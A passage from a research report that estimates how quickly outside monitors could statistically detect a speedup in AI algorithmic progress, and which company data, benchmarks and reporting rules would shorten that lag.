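Precise measurements and frequent entries should make a change of slope much easier to detect. Patel and Han estimate a yearly gain of 1.57-fold, with a range of 1.49 to 1.65. Based on the study's other error bars, that range appears to be one standard deviation either way. Over six years, this amounts to an error of about 0.13 powers of ten, roughly a quarter of the noise assumed earlier for trends in published compute.

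For the speedrun, a straight line through the 20 records from May to October 2025 falls by 0.25 powers of ten a year, with scatter of only 0.013. The lag formula then gives these times to detect a doubling, with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power:

| Design | Rate before (powers of ten a year) | Noise | New results a year | Lag, months | Lag if a jump is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend in published compute | 0.48 | 0.5 | 5 | 19 | 30 |
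| Patel and Han, yearly recipes | 0.20 | 0.13 | 1 | 24 | 38 |
| Same noise, monthly recipes | 0.20 | 0.13 | 12 | 11 | 17 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | 0.25 | 0.013 | 48 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Yearly retraining detects a speedup no faster than watching published compute, because one new recipe a year is too few and progress at small scale is slower. Monthly recipes would bring the lag below a year. Four times as many repeats would halve the chance error and cut the lag to about 7 months if chance were the only source of noise. But results also vary because some recipes are worse than their predecessors. In Patel and Han's results, one newer recipe fell behind GPT-2's at the largest scale, and one newer text collection did worse than the one from 2019.

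Experiments on this scale need little compute. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final set in three days on eight V100 chips, which were already several generations old.

Measurement error in the speedrun is small. To verify a result, Prime Intellect required the average of eight runs to beat the target by a margin that chance alone would produce about once in a thousand attempts. Under this rule, the baseline needed 3,290 steps, 1.2% more than the 3,250 the contest had accepted.

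But the five-week lag is unrealistically short, because consecutive speedrun results tend to fall on the same side of the trend line. The correlation between neighbouring errors is about 0.7, which raises the lag to just over two months. Even that is too optimistic, for a reason that also applies to other measures of algorithmic progress.

### When progress comes in steps

The lag formula treats each new result as an independent draw around a trend line. In the speedrun, each record builds on the one before, so a large saving carries over into all later records. The series therefore moves in steps, which a smooth line fits poorly.

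Suppose instead that improvements arrive at random, *λ* of them a year on average, and that each saves the same proportion of compute. In *T* years a monitor expects *λT* improvements, give or take √(*λT*). If the arrival rate doubles, the monitor expects *λT* extra ones, but the random variation grows too. With the same 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, detection requires:

*λT* ≈ 8

The monitor therefore has to wait as long as eight improvements used to take. If some improvements are much larger than others, the wait is longer, because a few large ones can arrive close together by chance. The eight is then multiplied by the average squared size of an improvement divided by the square of the average size, with sizes measured on a logarithmic scale.

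For the speedrun records from May to October 2025, that ratio is about 1.6, so the monitor has to wait for about 13 improvements. At the average pace between late January and October 2025, this takes nearly six months instead of five weeks. The earlier records were more uneven, with four of the first 40 improvements accounting for 46% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

A speedup would be much harder to detect in image classifiers. Hernandez and Brown found only five improvements on AlexNet's efficiency in seven years, and the first was by far the largest. At that pace, detecting a doubling would take about 15 years. The two changes that dominate Gundlach and colleagues' total came over eleven years, and at that rate, waiting for eight such changes would take more than four decades.

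Small innovations arrive more often than large ones, so a monitor could detect a change in their pace sooner. But Gundlach and colleagues attribute only 12% of the progress to small innovations. If AI agents doubled the rate of small innovations and did nothing else, the overall rate of progress would rise by 12%.

Averaging over many tasks should help somewhat, since breakthroughs on different tasks needn't happen at the same time. Hernandez and Brown cite a benchmark of 1,892 optimisation problems on which commercial software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, at a remarkably steady rate. They attribute some of that steadiness to the number and variety of the problems. Averaging would help less with an advance like the transformer, which improved results on many tasks at once.

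### Whether small experiments measure the right thing

A short lag is useful only if the experiment would detect the speedup a monitor cares about. Some of the speedrun's gains carry over to larger models. In January 2025, the record for the 124-million-parameter model was 15 times faster than its baseline. When Jordan scaled the same methods up to a 350-million-parameter model, the speedup over that model's baseline was 12-fold. An earlier version, about 3.5 times faster than the baseline at small scale, cut the cost of training a 1.5-billion-parameter model by a factor of 2.5. Developers have also used Muon in much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

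Other methods probably work only at small scale, and Jordan names some that he doubts will transfer. Innovations whose benefits grow with scale are a worse problem for monitoring, because they can look unremarkable in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers may overlook some of them for this reason. They also raise the possibility of methods that do worse at small scale and better at large scale, which a contest like the speedrun would reject.

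Retraining at frontier scale would capture those gains, but it again makes algorithmic progress hard to separate from growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of transformers that share one design and differ only in compute, which grows about 4.1-fold a year. The series appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. If compute grew about 17-fold a year instead, the apparent rate against the LSTM would double with no change in the algorithms. A monitor can avoid this false speedup by fixing both the compute and the old recipe in advance, but would then miss real gains that appear only at larger scales.

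A fixed target also encourages entrants to optimise for the test itself. Two of the speedrun's 2025 records include changes to how much earlier text the model can use during the final test, which improve the measured score without making training more efficient. With the record down to about 80 seconds, fixed overheads such as loading data take up a growing share of the time, so *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* recommends counting operations instead of seconds. In the spring of 2026, progress on the speedrun slowed while Anthropic's models were, by METR's estimate, improving nearly twice as fast as before, so a monitor who relied on the speedrun would have concluded that progress was slowing.

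All of these experiments also stop at pre-training. The 2024 acceleration came largely with reasoning models and reinforcement learning, so none of these designs would have detected it, even with more runs. Patel and Han say the pace of pre-training is no longer the most important question for overall AI progress, because so much of the recent gain has come from reinforcement learning.

Lastly, outsiders can retrain models only with methods they know about. If companies publish a method a year after they start using it, a test that needs six months of data takes eighteen months. The test misses methods they never publish. Company researchers could run the same comparisons on new methods as soon as they adopt them, and could include reinforcement learning, but an outside monitor would learn the results only if the company reported them.

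## Which additional data would shorten the lag, and by how much

AI companies hold most of the data that would shorten the detection lag. They know how much compute each training run used, they test models long before releasing them, and they compare new methods with old ones in their research. With this data, an outside monitor could probably detect a doubling in the rate of algorithmic progress 5 to 10 months after it began, instead of about 18.

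### The delay before any data exist

The lag formula starts counting when the trend line bends, which happens after research speeds up. Researchers first have to test a new idea in small experiments. If it works, they use it in the next large training run, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. The company then tests the model and releases it, and outsiders measure it. A time horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks. METR published its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview a month after Anthropic announced the model, and at that point still had none for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3.

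Suppose the experiments take one month, training takes three, and a score is published two months after training ends. The public trend then bends six months after research speeds up, and better statistics can't shorten that delay. The delay matters most for large speedups. On the ECI, a fivefold speedup takes only about two months to detect after the bend, so about six of the eight months pass before anyone outside the lab has a relevant score.

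A company can repeatedly improve an existing model through reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, so faster progress in those methods should show up earlier than faster progress in pre-training.

### Training compute

If developers disclosed their training compute, a monitor who subtracts the effect of compute from ECI scores could detect a doubling in the pace of algorithmic progress 7.6 months after the bend, rather than about 12. With outside estimates, the monitor has compute figures for only five models a year, and the noise is 3.7 ECI points, more of it from errors in those estimates than from scatter in ability. Disclosure would cut the noise to 2.5 points and let the monitor use all eight frontier models a year. If the monitor instead tracked the compute needed to reach a fixed ability, disclosure would cut the lag from 19 months to 11.

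Disclosure also keeps a slowdown in compute growth from hiding a speedup in algorithmic progress. If training compute stopped growing just as algorithmic progress doubled, a monitor with exact compute figures would still detect the change in about 7.6 months, while a monitor without them would need years.

A wrong value of *k*, the capability gained per unit of log compute, could still make a change in compute growth look like an algorithmic speedup. The figures would also need to cover pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data separately, because a single total would have hidden most of what changed in 2024.

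### Unreleased models and checkpoints

Access to unreleased models provides more data and provides it sooner. Going from eight models a year to sixteen cuts the lag from 7.6 months to 6. Testing each model as soon as training ends also removes the two-month wait for a public score, so the total saving is close to four months.

Adding more checkpoints (saved versions) of the same models shortens the lag much less than adding new models. dprkay noticed that two unreleased models in METR's chart of Anthropic's progress share dates with public ones, and took them to be different checkpoints of the same pre-trained models. The scores in each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. An unusually good pre-trained model will have unusually good checkpoints. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, adding a second checkpoint for every model shortens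 the lag by only 3%, compared with 21% for doubling the number of independent models.

### Repeated runs inside the companies

A company could also use its current methods to retrain a model every month, at a fixed amount of compute, and compare it with a model trained on an old recipe. If the noise were 0.13 powers of ten, as in the public experiments on yearly recipes, and algorithms were improving 6-fold a year, a doubling of that pace would take about 4 months to detect, or about 6 months if the runs were quarterly. The results would be available within a month or so of a new idea, long before a frontier model used it.

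These runs also solve the problem of a short record, because a company can go back and retrain its recipes from 2023 and 2024.

Progress comes in steps, which limits how much the lag can shrink. The monitor has to wait as long as eight equal improvements used to take, which is about 5 months for a company that normally finds 20 a year. The wait rises to 8 months if the improvements vary in size as much as those in the NanoGPT speedrun. Small runs also miss gains that appear only at large scale, so the company would need to repeat some comparisons with more compute.

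### Benchmarks with headroom

A test gives the most information about a model that answers about half of its questions correctly. With the S-shaped curve that these indices use, the information from one question is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the model gets it right. This product is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and 0.0475 when *p* is 95%, so a test needs about five times as many questions at 95% for the same precision. With the same number of questions, the noise is 2.3 times as large, which makes the lag 1.7 times as long if there is no other noise.

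This happens with METR's time horizons. The next table converts the width of each model's interval into months of progress, assuming that horizons double every 89 days.

| Model | Time horizon | Interval | Width in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 11 |
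| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 8 |

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the Opus 4.6 figures and attributes the wide interval to a task set that models had nearly saturated. Mythos Preview's interval is narrower, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours on those tasks unreliable, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the interval suggests.

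Adding harder tasks would shorten the lag by making the estimates less noisy. When METR raised the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31 in January 2026, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. The noise implied by the whole interval fell by about 40%, which would shorten the lag by 29% if there were no other noise. But METR had measured how long people take on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

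These estimates matter less for trends than for levels. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals for individual models by 14%, but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A bias that grows with task difficulty could still make the doubling time wrong. This could happen if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled testers, for example, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

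In November, METR updated its measurements again, using a new set of much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. METR's January estimate of the doubling time for models since 2024 was 89 days, or 2.9 months. The difference may reflect the change in tasks rather than a slowdown. To compare the two figures properly, a monitor has to run the old models on the new tasks. METR managed this for only 14 of 33 models in January, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. Continued access to old models would therefore help monitors, as would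 access to new ones.

The update also includes tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI had a similar result when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard for an Epoch employee.

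Such tests have plenty of headroom, but a test reveals little if every model fails it or every model passes it. Graded scores are more informative. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation-design task, where every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That shows progress, but a handful of such tasks can't measure its rate.

Tests based on real work may also follow a different trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with data on tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted. Staff giving models harder work as the models improve could partly explain this. A monitor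 shouldn't combine the two kinds of horizon in one trend line.

### The months saved

The next table shows how long it would take to detect a doubling of algorithmic progress when these data are added one at a time, with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. In the fourth row, tests with enough headroom reduce the noise to the 1.2 points seen in recent ECI records. The last row is a separate approach.

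| Data available | Noise (ECI points) | Results a year | Delay before data, months | Lag after the bend, months | Total, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public scores, outside compute estimates | 3.7 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Plus disclosed compute | 2.5 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Plus unreleased models | 2.5 | 16 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Plus tests with headroom | 1.2 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Monthly fixed-recipe runs at the company | 1.3 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

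The order of improvements matters, because reducing smaller sources of noise helps little while the largest remains. Better tests alone would let a monitor with poor compute estimates detect a speedup only about a month and a half sooner.

These lags all assume that the monitor knows the old trend and can rule out a one-off jump. If a jump is possible, the totals range from 24 months in the first row to 8 in the last. Uncertainty about the old trend lengthens the lag most for the noisiest data. With only 21 months of data on the old trend, the lag after the bend rises from 12 to 26 months in the first row, but only from 3.7 to 4.5 months in the fourth.

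### Signs that AI is doing the research

A monitor could also look at how companies do their research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, including how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, how it divides its compute between uses, and how much of its research spending goes on capital instead of staff. Others concern oversight, such as how often companies use AI for high-stakes decisions. The paper recommends using the metrics together because none tracks automation perfectly.

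These signs can appear months before any effect on released models, since AI has to do the research before a company can use the results to train a model. They can also change too fast to be mistaken for noise. According to the September paper by Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

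But a large rise in AI's share of the work can have a small effect on progress. Suppose AI does a share *a* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Research labour then becomes 1/(1 − *a*) times as productive. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and compute for experiments are equally important, so the rate of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Algorithms supply about 54% of overall progress in the 2025 estimates, which gives:

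| Share of work done by AI | Research labour | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress | Months to detect on the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times | 26 |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 14 |
| 80% | 5 times | 2.2 times | 1.7 times | 7 |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.2 times | 5 |

Cotra also estimates that doubling overall progress takes roughly ten times the labour, though she adds that this multiple has to keep growing as ideas get harder to find. The table probably overstates the effect at any given AI share, because agents take time to do the work and people have to check it. Agents also do work that nobody would have bothered with before, which raises AI's share without replacing any human labour.

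Productivity is also hard to measure directly. In a trial with data from early 2025, METR let experienced open-source programmers choose their own tasks, then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Among developers from the first trial, AI cut the time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. Among new recruits, the cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

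METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore lost the people and tasks that AI probably helped most. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse. In addition, developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

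This bias gets worse as AI becomes more useful, so a trial like this could miss the acceleration it was meant to detect. Giving every developer the same fixed tasks would avoid some of the problem. Surveys are easier to repeat, but METR's earlier study found that developers' estimates of their own speedup could be quite unreliable.

Compute use is a weak measure of progress for the same reason. A company that spends a growing share of its compute on research agents clearly finds them valuable, but it has less compute left for experiments. These indicators are most useful for explaining a bend once it appears, and Anthropic's threshold requires such an explanation.

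### What companies have to report

Current law requires little of this data. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, which Anterola and colleagues summarise as risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. That definition sets no limit on the rate of progress. In their September paper, Chan and colleagues argue that these laws and the European Union's code of practice either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators to report.

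They propose that companies send standard reports to governments and outside auditors. To detect the start of an intelligence explosion, the reports would include the fraction of research contributions that AI produces and the improvements in algorithmic efficiency. AI's share of contributions is an early sign of automation, and the efficiency figures could be the fixed-recipe results in the last row of the earlier table. They also suggest placing inspectors inside some companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. Inspectors could see unreleased models and compute records without the companies having to publish them.

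A reporting rule also needs a shared test. Anterola and colleagues propose measuring AI progress, establishing its baseline trend, and determining whether a model breaks that trend. They intend this as a common minimum that outsiders can audit, and any company could adopt a stricter threshold. If OpenAI means three months by "several months", a minimum of five times the old trend for three months could cover both OpenAI's definition and Anthropic's.

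### Is three months enough for a fivefold speedup?

If progress became five times as fast, three months of ECI scores would be enough to show that something had changed. About two frontier models come out in that time, and they would score 7 and 14 points above the old trend line on average. The noise is 2.5 points, so chance alone would almost never produce such scores.

Showing that the faster pace has lasted is much harder, because a one-off jump of 10 points would also put both models far above the old line. To rule out such a jump, the monitor has to compare the two models with each other. The later model should be 7 points further above the old line than the earlier one, but the noise in the difference is 3.5 points, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect this difference only 63% of the time. With sixteen models a year, four would fall within the three months, and the detection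 rate would rise to 93%.

Detecting a fivefold speedup takes about 8 months with public data on the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. Monthly fixed-recipe runs could shorten that to two to three months.

The lag also depends on the standard of proof. A rule that requires confidence that the speedup factor is at least 5 would nearly always miss a speedup of exactly 5. A better rule is to require an estimate of about 5 and strong evidence that the factor is above 2.

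The three months also start only when the trend in released models bends. If that happens six months after research speeds up, research would have been running at five times its old pace for nine months by the time the speedup was detected. The extra progress would equal three years of research at the old pace, and much of it would not yet have been used in a training run.

### Choosing the rule in advance

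A fixed test gives one answer on a date the monitor chooses beforehand. It suits a specific question, such as whether progress doubled after a company gave its researchers a new model. Detecting a doubling of overall progress on the ECI this way takes about 5 months of data. A running alarm such as CUSUM suits permanent monitoring because it can go off after any release. In the earlier example, it went off after 6 months.

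Another option is to update a probability with each model. The monitor multiplies the odds of a speedup by how much more likely the new score is on the faster trend than on the old one. Suppose the ECI's pace doubles and every model falls exactly on the new trend. The *n*th model is then 0.7*n* standard deviations above the old line, and the odds grow by a factor of e^((0.7*n*)²/2):

| Months since the bend | Factor from this model | Probability, starting from 10% | Probability, starting from 1% |
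|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 12% | 1% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 27% | 3% |
| 4.5 | 9.1 | 77% | 24% |
| 6 | 50 | 99% | 94% |

The starting belief hardly matters by the sixth month, but it matters a lot before then, so a company and a regulator could disagree for months about the same data. They could reduce this by agreeing on a starting probability in advance, and they would also need to include a one-off jump among the possibilities. With a probability, a government could respond in stages, for example by asking for more data at 25% and ordering an audit at 75%. That seems a better fit than a yes-or-no test, since the first useful responses take little effort.

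Fixing the details of any detection rule beforehand saves time. Searching for the breakpoint lengthens the lag by about a third, so choosing the date in advance saves about two and a half months for a doubling of algorithmic progress with disclosed compute. Companies could make this possible by reporting when a new model enters wide internal use. The monitor could then set the breakpoint at that date plus an agreed delay, before seeing any results.

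The choice of metric matters in the same way. If an analyst tries five independent metrics at a 5% false alarm rate and reports the best result, the chance of a false alarm is 23%. A stricter test for each metric brings that chance back to 5% but makes the lag 17% longer. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so an agreed method would have settled more of that dispute than a few extra models would have.

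### Confidentiality, gaming and false alarms

Companies have a real reason to keep these data secret, as Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment showed. In their March paper, Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public. Totals would protect individual companies but delay detection. If one of four equal companies doubles its pace, the average pace rises by only a quarter. Although averaging also halves the noise, the lag is still 59% longer than if the monitor had that company's own figures.

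A company could reveal less without losing precision by reporting an index. It would set its algorithmic efficiency in one quarter to 100 and report only later changes, which are all a monitor needs to measure a speedup. Rivals would learn how fast the company was improving, but not its methods or how much compute it used. The rate of improvement is still valuable to them, so auditors may need to see the index before the public does.

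Developers can also game time-horizon measurements. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of METR's tasks lasting between 1 minute and 16 hours come from a collection with published descriptions. Only 14 tasks fell in one important range of lengths, and many of them resembled cybersecurity contests. A developer could train a model on such contests and raise its measured time horizon without a matching rise in general ability. Keeping tasks secret and replacing them regularly would help, provided the evaluator also runs old models on the new tasks.

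If crossing a threshold can halt development, a company has an incentive to make its progress look slow. It would have to understate its efficiency by a growing factor, because a constant one would leave the measured growth rate unchanged. If algorithms normally improve 6-fold a year, a company hiding a doubling of that pace, to 36-fold a year, would have to understate its efficiency by a factor of 2.4 after six months and 6 after a year. It could do this by claiming to have used far more compute than it had, which an inspector could check against its chips and electricity bills. It could also leave its best new methods out of the monthly runs, which would be harder to detect.

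More monitoring also produces more false alarms. If monitoring each of four companies produces one every ten years, a regulator will face one every two and a half years on average. The harm they do depends on how the regulator responds. In the simulations, an alarm raises the probability of a speedup from 10% to only 21%, but that could still justify sending inspectors to examine the company's fixed-recipe runs. If the inspectors' test has 90% power, a 5% false alarm rate and errors independent of the first alarm's, a positive result would raise the probability to 83%.
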